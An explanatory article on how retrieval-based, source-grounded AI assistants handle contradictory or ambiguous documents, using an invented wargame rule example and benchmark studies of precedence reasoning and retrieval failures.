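# How reliable are source-grounded AI assistants when the documents are ambiguous or contradict each other?

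## What is source-grounded question answering, and in what ways can sources disagree?

In source-grounded question answering, a language model answers questions from a given set of documents, with citations, instead of from what it learned in training. People use it on contracts, company policies, research papers, lecture notes and game rulebooks. These assistants usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the documents for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt (the text the model receives), and the model writes its answer from them. The citations let a reader check each statement against its source, but they help less when the sources disagree, because the reader can then find support for more than one answer.

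Take an invented example. Board wargames often come in series, where one rulebook holds the rules that all the games share and each game adds a shorter book of its own. Suppose a player uploads both books, and they contain these rules:

- Series rule 9.2: An unsupplied unit loses one step at the end of the turn.
- Game rule 3.4: In winter turns an unsupplied unit loses two steps.
- Series rule 1.1: Where a game's rules differ from the series rules, the game's rules apply.

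A unit is a playing piece that represents a military formation, steps measure its remaining strength, and a unit is unsupplied when it has no open route to its supplies. The player asks, "How many steps does an unsupplied unit lose?" The rules give a definite answer (one step, or two in winter turns), but only when all three are read together.

### From documents to an answer

A RAG system begins by cutting the documents into passages, because most of a long document is irrelevant to any one question. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues built CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 questions, each with the web pages that a search engine returned for it. For most of their question sets, they took the first ten Google results, extracted the full text of each page and divided it into windows of 512 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, so a window holds somewhat under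 400 English words. Consecutive windows overlapped by 256 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the edge of one usually appeared whole in the next.

Then comes the search. An embedding model, a smaller network that turns text into a list of numbers, converts the question into a vector q and each passage into a vector p. Its training has taught it to place a question near the passages that answer it. The score of a passage is the dot product of the two vectors,

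score(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ,

and the system sorts the passages by that score. Cattan and colleagues used an embedding model named TAS-B and kept the most relevant windows of each page. Deployed systems often do more. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, a study of how far arguments in the prompt shift a model's stance, describe pipelines in which the assistant first composes its own search queries, and in which the ranking takes account of a source's credibility and date as well as its topic.

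The system puts the few highest-ranked passages in the prompt, with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages and cite them. The model then writes its answer without seeing anything the search left out. For the supply question, rules 9.2 and 3.4 should both rank high because both are about unsupplied units and steps. Rule 1.1 mentions neither, so a similarity search may well miss it.

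Cutting documents into pieces can also make them seem to contradict each other when they don't. Cattan and colleagues noticed this with the short snippets Google shows under each search result. For the question "When did Toyota first come?" the snippets gave 1933, 1937, 1955 and other years. The full articles showed that the years were for different events, such as the start of different company divisions and the first car releases, so the researchers went back to the full pages. A 512-token passage keeps more context than a snippet, but it can still lose the text that shows what it applies to, for instance when the heading "Winter turns" ends up in one passage and the rule beneath it in another.

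Instead of searching, a system can put the whole documents in the prompt. If the prompt includes both rulebooks, the model is certain to receive rule 1.1 but may not use it. The documents must fit in the context window, the largest amount of text that a model can take in at once.

### Gemini Notebook

Google's Gemini Notebook is a familiar product of this kind. Google introduced it in 2023 as Project Tailwind, then renamed it NotebookLM, and gave it its present name on 16 July 2026 (*NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, 2026). A news report with the same title gives Google's count of over 30 million users and more than 600,000 organisations (Li, 2026).

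A user creates a notebook and adds sources such as PDFs, web pages, Google Docs and video transcripts. According to Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*, a free notebook holds up to 50 sources of up to 500,000 words each, and the user can select a few of them for the chat to use. The main promise, made in Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*, is that chat responses use only data from the sources. Citations are direct quotes, and clicking one opens the quote in context. If the sources don't contain the answer, the assistant doesn't give one, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, which was written when the product was called NotebookLM.

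That promise is less simple now, because Google's same page about chat also describes newer, experimental functions that search the web and run code, which work even in a notebook with no sources. A player who wants an answer from the rulebooks alone has reason to check where the answer came from.

Whether the model reads whole documents or selected passages depends on the size of the notebook. According to Google's *General Information*, an older help page, the system searched the sources first only when they exceeded the context window. *Chat in NotebookLM* (Agrawal, 2025), a Google announcement, said the chat would use the full one-million-token window of Google's Gemini models, but also described a retrieval and ranking step that explores the sources from several angles. Google's current help page, *Learn about Gemini Notebook*, says retrieval happens when a notebook contains "many sources"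 but gives no threshold. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, so two rulebooks would fit many times over, while a free notebook filled to its limit of 25 million words would be more than thirty times too large. For notebooks between these sizes, users cannot tell from the current help page whether the model reads whole documents or selected passages.

Google does not import footnotes or comments from Google files, so an exception in a footnote is missing from the notebook and can't be found by the search. Files from Google Drive update automatically every few minutes, but a PDF of last year's rules stays the same until the user replaces it, and a notebook can hold two editions at once. Google also advises users to name a source in the question, which narrows the search. But in the supply question, a player who names the series rulebook may steer the search away from game rule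 3.4.

These help pages explain what happens when the sources don't contain an answer, but not what the chat does when two sources give different answers.

### Why a grounded answer can be wrong

Grounding is the degree to which the passages supplied support the statements in an answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, measure it under the name of faithfulness. An automatic evaluator breaks the answer into single claims and judges for each whether the evidence supports it. The score is

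faithfulness = number of supported claims ÷ number of all claims.

The researchers point out that this score does not measure factual correctness, because a true statement lowers it if the evidence does not contain that statement. A wrong answer can also score well if the evidence supports it. Suppose it is a winter turn, the player has told the assistant so, and the prompt contains both rule 9.2 and rule 3.4. The answer "one step, by series rule 9.2" is wrong, but it can score a perfect 1 because its only claim is supported word for word by rule 9.2. The answer "two steps, by game rule 3.4" has equally good support and can also score 1.

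Checking the citation can catch invented statements, but it does not reveal this error, because the quotation is genuine, appears where the citation says it does, and matches the answer. To discover the error, the player would have to find a rule that the answer does not cite, and a player who needs the assistant is unlikely to know where to look for it.

In the same study, GPT-5 scored 88.5% for faithfulness and 68.0% for accuracy on questions where the evidence came from different dates. Faithfulness is scored by claim and accuracy by whole answer, so one figure cannot simply be subtracted from the other, but a high faithfulness score did not guarantee a right answer.

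### Six kinds of disagreement

Two passages strictly contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same case. Many apparent contradictions do not meet this definition, and the right answer depends on why the passages differ.

The supply rules are a case of override, in which a specific rule replaces a general one within its scope. Both rules are correct and current, and Rule 9.2 still applies to every turn outside winter. Rule 1.1 is a precedence clause, a sentence that determines which text to follow when two differ. Contracts with special conditions and company policies with local exceptions have the same structure.

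Outdated text is different because the older passage no longer applies. If a second edition of the series rulebook raised the loss in rule 9.2 to two steps, a notebook with both editions would contain two versions of the rule, and the assistant should ignore the first. Cattan and colleagues give the example of the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, which is 35, 37 or 38 in their benchmark's pages, depending on when each was written.

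Passages may also differ in scope, with each true of different cases. A rule about land units and a rule about ships can set different losses without conflicting. Whether public transport is faster than driving, another question in CONFLICTS, depends on the city. Differences in scope are easy to confuse with overrides, but rules with separate scopes never apply to the same case. Rule 9.2, as written, also covers winter turns, and only the precedence clause excludes them.

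Sources can also differ in opinion. On whether fasting benefits people with diabetes, some pages in CONFLICTS reported weight loss and a lower need for insulin, while another advised diabetics against fasting. Two articles on strategy might similarly disagree over whether an unsupplied unit is worth saving. There is no later edition or precedence clause to settle such a dispute.

The simplest kind of disagreement occurs when one source contains a plain error. One page in the benchmark gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*. Another lists the season as running from 4 April to 30 May, so the first page's writer probably mistook the finale's date for the premiere's. The equivalent in a player's notebook would be a home-made summary sheet with a misprint.

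Finally, a single passage, or the question itself, can be ambiguous. "CI" in police usage can mean a confidential informant or a circle inspector, and both answers are correct. The supply question is also ambiguous, because the player does not say whether it is winter. An assistant can therefore fail on it either by mishandling the override or by guessing the season.

### How published taxonomies divide the ground

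The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu et al., 2024) instead sorts conflicts by where the conflicting information is. In a context-memory conflict, text in the prompt differs from what the model learned in training. In an inter-context conflict, two texts in the prompt differ from each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, so it answers the same question differently when the wording changes. Disagreements between uploaded documents are all inter-context conflicts, whatever their cause.

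*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) restates this three-way split and lists noise, outdated documents and deliberately planted misinformation as causes of inter-context conflicts. Each of these causes implies that something is wrong with one of the texts, which is not true of an override. The paper focuses on a special case, contradictions between an AI agent's memory and the written procedures it follows, and treats the two as equally authoritative. That assumption does not fit an override either, because an explicit rule ranks one text above the other.

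CONFLICTS has finer divisions, and its designers attached a desired behaviour to each:

- No conflict: the sources give equivalent answers, and the assistant should answer directly.
- Complementary information: the sources give different answers that one person could accept together, and the assistant should combine them without staging a debate.
- Conflicting opinions or research outcomes: the assistant should report the disagreement neutrally.
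- Outdated information: the assistant should go by the most recent source.
- Misinformation: the assistant should disregard the inaccurate source.

Even people found these categories hard to tell apart. Cattan and colleagues had two annotators with linguistic expertise label each question independently and reconcile their labels, and then had a third review the result. They found 161 questions without conflict, 115 with complementary information, 115 with conflicting opinions, 62 with outdated information and only 5 with misinformation. They attribute the low misinformation count to search engines, which rank unreliable pages lower.

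The annotators could also choose the label "Other", but never did. The researchers take this as a sign that their taxonomy is comprehensive, which is a fair reading for questions that people use the open web to answer. But their questions came from four existing collections of general-knowledge and yes-or-no questions, and the documents were web pages. Such material seldom contains a general rule, an exception and a clause that ranks them, so the unused label is weak evidence that the taxonomy also covers rulebooks, contracts or policies.

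Yang and colleagues divide the 5,781 samples in their CONTEXTCONFLICT dataset into six types of conflict, each with roughly the same number of samples. Three types have a single right answer. In misinformation conflicts, a plausible false claim contradicts a true one. In inferential conflicts, different lines of reasoning or sets of premises lead to different conclusions. In temporal conflicts, the statements are true at different times. For the other three types, the model should write a balanced summary. In perspective conflicts, the sources express opposing views. In ambiguity conflicts, the documents are about different things with the same name, which is a narrower sense of "ambiguity" than the one above. In granularity conflicts, the sources answer at different levels of detail, as when one medical diagnosis names a broad syndrome and another names the specific pathogen causing it.

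The researchers also distinguish explicit conflicts, which a reader can detect by direct comparison with at most one step of inference, from implicit ones, which take at least two. The conflict between the supply rules would probably count as implicit. To see that rule 3.4 takes precedence in winter, a reader has to notice that it differs from rule 9.2, recognise that the first belongs to a game and the second to the series, and apply rule 1.1.

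The kinds of disagreement described earlier match the categories of the two datasets only in part:

| Kind of disagreement | Nearest category in CONFLICTS | Nearest category in CONTEXTCONFLICT |
|---|---|---|
| Override | None | None; granularity comes closest |
| Outdated text | Outdated information | Temporal |
| Different scope | Complementary information | None |
| Difference of opinion | Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Perspective |
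| Plain error | Misinformation | Misinformation, or inferential if the fault lies in the reasoning |
| Ambiguity | Complementary information | Ambiguity, for shared names only |

Overrides don't belong under granularity, although both pair something general with something specific. When sources differ in granularity, as when one names a syndrome and another names the pathogen, both are true of the same patient, and a summary should explain that they are compatible. With an override, the general statement is false in the specific case. If the general rule says a unit loses one step but the winter rule says it loses two, "one step" is false in a winter turn.

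The categories of CONFLICTS fit no better, and each would mislead an assistant differently. If it treated the supply rules as a difference of opinion, it would present both sides and leave the player without a ruling. If it treated rule 9.2 as misinformation, it would discard a rule that governs every turn outside winter. Complementary information is closer, because the full answer combines the two rules, but that category is for answers that are compatible from the start, and these are compatible only because of rule 1.1. If the assistant treated rule 9.2 as outdated, it would often give the right number for winter by luck, since a game's own rules are usually published after those of its series. But if the publisher later reissued the series rulebook with rule 9.2 unchanged, the general rule would be the newer text, and an assistant that went by the date would answer "one step" for winter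 too.

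## How should a general rule and a specific override be reconciled, and can models do it?

Logicians call a rule defeasible if it holds by default but another rule can override it in particular cases. Their stock example is "birds fly", which is a sound rule even though penguins don't fly. Series rule 9.2, under which an unsupplied unit loses one step, is also defeasible.

Ordinary deductive logic does not accommodate such rules, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added. New facts can overturn a defeasible conclusion. For example, "this unit is unsupplied" implies that the unit loses one step, but that no longer follows once the player adds that it is winter.

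### The logic of exceptions

Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *BoardgameQA*, write a set of defeasible rules as a triple,

T = (F, R, O),

where F contains the facts, R the rules, and O a list of priorities between pairs of rules. When two rules lead to opposite conclusions, the conclusion of the higher-ranked rule stands. In their example, the only fact is that Tweety is a penguin. The rules are that penguins are birds (r₁), that birds fly (r₂) and that penguins do not fly (r₃), and the priority is r₃ > r₂. From r₁ and r₂ it follows that Tweety flies, and from r₃ that he doesn't. Because r₃ ranks above r₂, Tweety doesn't fly. Rule r₂ remains in R and still applies to sparrows.

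The supply rules fit the same form:

- Rule 9.2: if a unit is unsupplied, it loses one step.
- Rule 3.4: if a unit is unsupplied and it is winter, it loses two steps.
- Priority: 3.4 > 9.2.

Rule 1.1 is separate from the rules about units because it sets priorities among rules. It doesn't mention 3.4 or 9.2 by number, so a reader has to work out which takes priority from the book each rule appears in. A model needs the same information, but a passage cut from the middle of a PDF may not include the book's title.

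"One step" is harder to prove than "two steps". To prove "two steps", the reader only has to show that the unit is unsupplied and that it is winter, and can ignore rule 9.2 because it ranks lower. To prove "one step", the reader must show that the unit is unsupplied and that rule 3.4 does not apply. Kazemi and colleagues call these Type 1 and Type 2 conflicts. The default answer always depends on finding no exceptions, so it is only as reliable as the search for them.

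### Three principles of precedence

Many documents have no clause like rule 1.1. Lawyers have three old principles for such cases, each with a Latin name:

- Specific over general (*lex specialis*). Whoever wrote the narrow rule presumably had the narrow case in mind, and the rule would have no effect if the broad one prevailed.
- Later over earlier (*lex posterior*). A body that can make a rule can also replace it, and the newer text is the better guide to what it wants now.
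- Higher authority over lower (*lex superior*). A regulation cannot override the statute that authorises it, and a statute cannot override the constitution.

All three principles often lead to the same result. When they don't, someone has to rank them, and wargame publishers do this in different ways.

Multi-Man Publishing's *GTS Series Rules 1.1* (2011), the shared rulebook for a series of Second World War games, gives priority to the "exclusive" rules in each game's own booklet: "The exclusive rules always take precedence over the series rules should the two conflict." A GMT Games series rulebook (2011) has nearly the same clause, though its shared rules are called Core Rules. Under both clauses, the individual game's rules prevail regardless of which book is newer.

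Compass Games' *CSS Series Rules booklet* does the opposite, since version 2.0 of its series rules applies to all the earlier games in the series and takes precedence over them. If an older game rule conflicts with a newer series rule, the game rule wins under Multi-Man Publishing's clause, but the series rule wins under Compass Games' clause. A player or model can't tell from general knowledge of wargames which rule applies, because the answer is in one sentence of the introduction, which many players skip.

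A third series mixes the two principles. According to PG-HQ's *Panzer Grenadier 4th Edition Annotated Rules*, the fourth edition of the series rules replaces conflicting rules in games published before it. For instance, its definitions of light and heavy woods supersede those in the older game *Elsenborn Ridge*. But a scenario rule stands as written if its purpose is to change a basic rule to better simulate particular units or conditions, such as the rule in some games that lets the M18 Hellcat, an American tank destroyer, move and fire in the same turn. The reader therefore has to judge whether an older rule was meant to fill a gap in the old series rules or to make a deliberate exception. The new edition replaces the rule only if it was filling a gap, and the rule's wording may not make its purpose clear.

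When two texts have the same date and scope, the more authoritative one can still take precedence. Multi-Man Publishing supplies a long, chatty rulebook and a set of short rules for experienced players, and says the long one governs if the two differ.

Players of Magic: The Gathering, a card game with thousands of cards that change its rules, need rules of precedence in nearly every match. Under rule 101.1, as reproduced by Magic Judges, a card that contradicts the rulebook takes precedence, but it overrides "only the rule that applies to that specific situation". The one exception is that a player can always concede. Rule 101.2 adds a principle that is not among the three used by lawyers: if one effect allows something and another forbids it, the prohibition wins. So "You can't play lands this turn" beats "You may play an additional land this turn", even though neither text has to be later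 and both have the authority of a card. A reader who knew only the three legal principles might treat the extra land as a specific exception and get the ruling backwards.

### The supply question, step by step

The player asked, "How many steps does an unsupplied unit lose?" A careful person would first collect the rules that could apply. Rule 9.2 applies to every unsupplied unit, and rule 3.4 applies to unsupplied units only in winter turns.

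In an ordinary turn, only rule 9.2 applies, so the unit loses one step. In a winter turn, rule 3.4 also applies and gives a different number. Under rule 1.1, 3.4 prevails because it is in the game's own book, so the unit loses two steps. The player has not mentioned the season, so the full answer is "one step, or two in a winter turn", with all three rules cited.

An override replaces only the part of the general rule that it contradicts. Rule 9.2 places the loss at the end of the turn, while rule 3.4 gives no time. Under rule 1.1, the game's rules take precedence only where the two books differ. They don't differ on timing, so the two-step winter loss also happens at the end of the turn.

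Small changes to the documents change the answer, or the reason for it:

| Documents | Ordinary turn | Winter turn | What decides the winter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | One step | Two steps | Rule 1.1 |
| Rule 1.1 removed | One step | Two steps, probably | Specific over general, by inference |
| Rule 3.4 without "In winter turns" | Two steps | Two steps | Rule 1.1 |
| Erratum changes "two" to "three" in rule 3.4 | One step | Three steps | The erratum, then rule 1.1 |

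Without rule 1.1, a careful person would still answer "two in winter", because rule 3.4 would be pointless if 9.2 prevailed over it, but they would add that this is an inference and that the answer isn't settled in either book. It would also be harder to exclude the reading in which both rules apply in full and the unit loses three steps, one under 9.2 and two under 3.4. That reading is weak because rule 3.4 doesn't contain the word "additional", but two players could argue about it in good faith. It would be sensible for them to agree on a ruling before the game starts or ask the publisher.

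Suppose instead that rule 3.4 reads "An unsupplied unit loses two steps." The two rules now have the same conditions, and rule 1.1 gives the game's version priority, so the unit loses two steps in every turn of this game. Rule 9.2 no longer applies on this point, and the player no longer needs to mention the season. Before answering, a careful reader would check whether rule 3.4 appears under a heading such as "Winter turns", which would again limit it to winter.

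The last row supposes that "two" was a misprint and that the publisher later issues an erratum, a notice of correction, changing it to "three". Specificity doesn't settle the choice between the printed rule and the erratum, because they cover the same case. The erratum takes precedence because it is later and comes from the same authority. Rule 1.1 then ranks the corrected rule above 9.2, so reaching the answer requires two principles, applied in turn. A good answer would mention that the printed book still has the wrong number, since the opponent may be reading it. Until the erratum appears, nobody could tell from the documents that anything was wrong, and "two" would be the best available answer.

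"Two steps in winter" is right in three of the four rows, but not always for the same reason. In *GT-FENG*, a framework for checking answers against the rules of a particular place and date, Feng (2026) points out that when several rules give the same value, the answer alone cannot show which one the model used. Wrong answers can be ambiguous in the same way. Feng examined two models' answers about income limits for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, whose limits vary by state. Once the comparison included the state's own records, more than half of the models' stable wrong answers matched two or more documented sources. A test of precedence therefore has to examine the model's reasoning, or change the documents and see whether the answer changes too.

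### When the order of precedence is in the prompt

BoardgameQA does test the reasoning. Its problems are software-generated scenes from an imaginary board game, each with facts, rules and explicit statements of which rule ranks higher. In one, a frog has $81, a lion $48 and a dog $3. Under rule R1, a frog with more money than the lion and the dog together builds a power plant near the cat's green fields. Under rule R2, which ranks above R1, anything that attacks those fields does not build there. The frog builds the plant, because its $81 is more than the other two animals' combined $51 and no fact shows that it attacks the fields. As in the supply question in an ordinary turn, a higher-ranked exception exists but does not apply.

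The model had to label each conclusion as proved, disproved or unknown. The three labels were equally common, so guessing would score about 33%. Kazemi and colleagues tested the models of the day. They retrained some, including the older Google models BERT and T5, on 1,000 examples, and gave Google's larger PaLM models a few worked examples in the prompt. The retrained models did reasonably well when a problem took one step of reasoning and much worse when it took two or three. PaLM did poorly regardless of the number of steps.

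Every model became less accurate as the researchers made conflicts more common. When they checked the proofs behind correct labels, they found that all the models had often reached the label by a wrong proof. PaLM usually picked out the right rules but handled the priorities between them badly. The models did slightly better on problems made up mostly of Type 1 conflicts, in which they could ignore the lower-ranked rule, as one would expect if proving that an exception doesn't apply is harder.

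These results are out of date because the models are from 2022 or earlier. The nearest equivalent for current models is *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026), which tested exceptions to exceptions. The researchers work for Aethis, which is developing a rule engine as an alternative to letting a language model decide, so they have a commercial interest in finding failures. The paper nonetheless reports when the failures went away.

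The models received the full text of a set of rules and the details of an applicant, and had to decide whether the applicant was eligible. The hardest material included an invented law on spacecraft crews, in which flight readiness depends on four conditions:

- A: the applicant has at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- B: the applicant is 60 or older, and is therefore exempt from A.
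- C: the mission is orbital, which cancels the exemption in B.
- D: the applicant has at least 1,000 flight hours, which overrides everything else.

In logical notation an applicant passes if

(B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D ∨ A,

that is, if the age exemption holds and nothing has cancelled it, or the applicant is a veteran, or the applicant meets the ordinary requirement. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence passes through D. A 60-year-old with 999 hours and a licence who applies for an orbital mission loses the age exemption but doesn't need it, because A holds.

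In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected both of these applicants in all three runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted both every time. Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly, and all seven errors were wrongful rejections. Simpson and colleagues then repeated the seven failed cases ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong, so taking the majority answer from several runs would not have caught the errors.

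The errors occurred in deeply nested rules. All the models tested on the simpler British requirement to show knowledge of life in the UK scored 100%. The leading models also scored 100% on the English-language requirement, which offers several alternative routes, though the small GPT-5-nano scored only 48.8%. The supply rules have a single exception, so on this evidence a leading model of early 2026 should handle them if it receives all three rules. It might have more trouble if the game exempted units in towns from rule 3.4 and a scenario then cancelled that exemption during a siege.

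By April, Opus 4.6's error rate on the spacecraft cases had dropped from 10% to 1.5%. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 96.6% to 100% on a set of insurance cases with a five-level chain of exceptions. Simpson and colleagues used the same prompt and model names both times, and neither company had announced a new version. A score measured one month may therefore not apply to the product someone uses the next.

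The researchers tried to fix this problem with a prompt that told the model to consider each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but there were now 20 wrongful acceptances because the model applied exemptions to people who did not qualify for them. Accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

The company's own engine made no errors on the benchmark, but its task was easier because it received the rules as formulas that people had already checked, while the language models had to read the text. Its perfect score shows that software can reliably carry out rules once someone has encoded them correctly. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not extend to finding the right text or turning it into formulas, and those are the hard parts for a player with two PDFs.

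### Policies and long rule texts

Company policies and official rules usually surround the exception with far more text. *DeonticBench* (2026) tests models on 6,232 tasks covering US federal taxes, airline baggage policies, immigration administration and state housing law. A model can answer in words or translate the rules into a program that a logic solver runs. The paper reports that leading models remained weak on the difficult subsets, that more reasoning effort did not consistently help, and that further training brought only limited gains.

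This can be consistent with the near-perfect scores of April 2026 on nested exceptions, because the tasks differ. Simpson and colleagues supplied the applicant's details as a tidy list of fields and asked only whether the person qualified. A baggage or tax problem comes with a long text, and the model has to work out which of many provisions apply before it can rank them. The likeliest explanation is that models now follow a chain of exceptions well once they have the relevant rules, but lose more accuracy when identifying those rules.

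A score for the final answer cannot distinguish between these possibilities. *RuleWeaver* (2026), a benchmark of everyday scenarios governed by written rules, therefore grades exception and conflict handling separately from the intermediate conclusions and the consistency of the final answer. In one published failure, an answer about a purchase with a warranty and a mandatory inspection before use scored 0 out of 12 for exception and conflict handling.

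### Rulebooks of real board games

*LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) presents LudoBench, the benchmark that comes closest to the situation of the player with a rulebook. It has 638 questions about five published games, ranging from *Kingdomino*, with a four-page rulebook, to *Pax Renaissance*, with 44 pages and about 247 rules. Each question comes with pictures of a game in progress. For the easiest questions, the model only has to say what the pictures show. For the middle group it has to apply the rules to that position, and for the hardest it has to find the best move. The models received the rulebook as text, as page images, or not at all.

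On the 200 questions about rules, nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025, averaged about 36%. Student hobbyists who could consult the rulebook scored 89.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because their average includes runs without the rulebook. But the best result for any model on any one game and format was 75%, by OpenAI's o3 on *Kingdomino*, and supplying the rules as text improved overall accuracy by no more than about 7% for any model.

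For 30 of the *Pax Renaissance* questions, Peper and colleagues checked separately whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had found the relevant rule and whether it had reached the right answer:

| Rulebook supplied | Found the relevant rule | Right answer, when it had found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 30 | 1 of 6 |
| Text | 22 of 30 | 14 of 22 |
| Page images | 27 of 30 | 15 of 27 |

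With page images, the model nearly always found the rule but still answered incorrectly almost half the time. Sometimes it misread the board. When asked how many blue concessions (a type of playing piece) were on the map, GPT-4o interpreted the rule correctly but counted four instead of two. Other errors came from getting the rule wrong. In *Kingdomino*, a territory's score is the number of its connected squares multiplied by the number of crowns in it. One answer included only the squares next to the crowns, three instead of five, and gave a total of 11 points instead of 17.

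LudoBench therefore shows that a model can still rule incorrectly with the right rule in its prompt, but it can't show how often models mishandle overrides, because it excludes ambiguous cases and gives each game one set of rules rather than a series book and a game book that disagree. Its reliance on pictures also lowers scores, which would not affect the supply question because a player can ask it entirely in words.

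### When the assistant has to know the order of authority

Legal research is harder than a wargame in one respect, because no single clause like rule 1.1 ranks all the documents. A lawyer has to know which court binds which. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial research tools on 202 legal questions between March and May 2024. All three tools retrieve and cite documents, and their makers had advertised them as largely free of invented material. The researchers registered the questions in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

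LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI accurately answered 65% of the questions, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research accurately answered 42%. Ask Practical Law AI was accurate on about 20%, mostly because it gave no complete answer to more than 60% of the questions. Hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%, and Westlaw's was the highest.

Magesh and colleagues found that one cause of hallucinated answers was inapplicable authority, where the answer relied on a document from the wrong jurisdiction, court or statute, or on an overruled decision. It contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Practical Law and 23% of those from Westlaw. Multiplying these shares by each tool's overall error rate gives roughly 6% to 8% of all questions. These figures include errors other than failures of precedence, and a single answer could have several causes.

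Individual cases show how each of the three principles can fail. Westlaw's tool claimed that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. The Nebraska court had not mentioned the earlier case. The Nebraska decision dates from 2017 and the federal one from 2013, so the principle of following the later decision conflicts with that of following the higher court, and the higher court prevails. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. The citation was genuine, so only someone who read the decision would have discovered that it supported the opposite.

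Ask Practical Law AI failed on a question with almost the same form as the supply example. Asked whether someone under a domestic-violence restraining order could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, the federal court region that includes Texas, the tool answered yes. It gave the general rule but left out an exception in the article it cited. The article stated the general federal ban on possession, then added that the Fifth Circuit's court of appeals had held the ban unconstitutional. That decision controlled the answer when the tool was tested, though the US Supreme Court later reversed it, in June 2024.

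Lexis+ AI made a different mistake on a question about employees who claim that an employer punished them for taking family leave. It answered that the Eleventh Circuit, another federal court region, had not settled whether these employees must show that they would not have been punished without the leave, or only that the leave was one factor. It cited a recent decision by that circuit's court of appeals alongside two other rulings, as if courts of equal rank disagreed. According to Magesh and colleagues, the recent decision controlled, and the other two were older and came from lower courts.

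One reason a model might wrongly apply a general rule, the researchers suggest, is that it has probably seen much more training text supporting the rule than text about the special condition. It may then rely on what it learned in training even when the retrieved document contains the exception. The test did not establish this, but the same imbalance would exist in a wargame series, where players of every game discuss the shared rules but only one game's players discuss rule 3.4.

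The products and the models behind them have changed since 2024, so the percentages do not measure how today's tools perform. The tested tools also had to know the ranking beforehand, whereas a model with rule 1.1 in its prompt can read it there.

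## Does the assistant work from the passages that matter?

Rule 1.1 can settle the supply question only if it is in the prompt and the model uses it. Before the model compares any rules, the search may leave out a passage that the answer depends on, or the model may answer from its training instead of the passages, for instance by using rules from an earlier edition or a better-known game in the series.

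### Why search favours the general rule

Rule 9.2 contains all four main words of the question "How many steps does an unsupplied unit lose?" Rule 3.4 does too, but it will probably score a little lower because it is also about winter, which the player didn't mention. Rule 1.1 bears on almost every question a player could ask, but it resembles few of them. It contains none of the main words in this one. An embedding model also compares meanings, but that helps little here because rule 1.1 is about books and the question is about units.

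An override may also use different words from the rule it replaces. If rule 3.4 read "In snow, formations out of supply suffer double attrition", a player would still understand it, but it would contain none of the question's four main words. The series book may also have a whole chapter on supply while the game book mentions it once, so a system that keeps only five passages could take all five from the series book.

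*CA-RAG* (2026), a paper on generating long documents that have to meet legal requirements, describes this pattern in data protection. When a standard RAG system wrote a section on transferring data to third parties, it often retrieved the general data-sharing policies but not the safeguards, such as standard contractual clauses or an impact assessment. Two methods with more adaptive search produced more coherent text but still left out obligations that depended on other parts of the documents. Adding the requirements to the writing instructions didn't reliably help, because the model still lacked the passages to support the missing clauses. The paper proposes a competing method and grades these omissions only as high, medium or low, so it is better evidence of the kind of failure than of its extent.

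Cross-references cause similar trouble. *ComplianceNLP* (2026), which describes a system for detecting gaps in regulatory compliance, examines 40 gaps that the system missed. In 29% of them, understanding the obligation required following three or more cross-references. Another 21% existed only under one country's version of a rule, which is close to an override. These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often the system fails on cross-references.

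### Rules cut off from their headings

A retrieved passage can be the right one and still lack the text that limits it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (De Martim, 2026), a theoretical paper on legal search, gives an example from Article 150 of Brazil's constitution. Item VI(b) names "religious entities and temples of any cult" and their charitable organisations, but imposes nothing on its own. The article's opening clause and the items between it and VI(b) state which public bodies are restricted and what they must not do to that group. A passage with only item VI(b) could rank high for a question about temples, and the model would have to guess the rule.

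That fragment is visibly incomplete. Missing context is harder to notice when the fragment is a full sentence, such as "An unsupplied unit loses two steps" without its heading "Winter turns". If rule 1.1 is also in the prompt, a model that applied it perfectly would get summer turns wrong. Overlapping passages help only when the heading is close to the rule, and in many rulebooks a heading applies to several pages.

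### How the chances multiply

A made-up calculation shows how quickly small gaps in the search add up. Suppose the search finds rule 9.2 with a chance of 0.9, rule 3.4 with a chance of 0.8 and rule 1.1 with a chance of 0.4, each independently of the others. Then

P(all three) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288,

so all three rules arrive in about 29% of cases. The other 71% are not equally bad:

| Rules in the prompt | Chance | Likely answer |
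|---|---|---|
| 9.2, 3.4 and 1.1 | 28.8% | One step, or two in winter, by rule 1.1 |
| 9.2 and 3.4, without 1.1 | 43.2% | Probably the same, but by inference |
| 9.2, without 3.4 | 18.0% | One step, which is wrong in winter |
| 3.4, without 9.2 | 8.0% | Two steps in winter, and a guess or nothing for other turns |
| Neither 9.2 nor 3.4 | 2.0% | No answer, or one from memory |

The 18% should worry the player most, because the prompt contains no sign of an exception and the answer can be wrong even when it sounds confident and is well cited.

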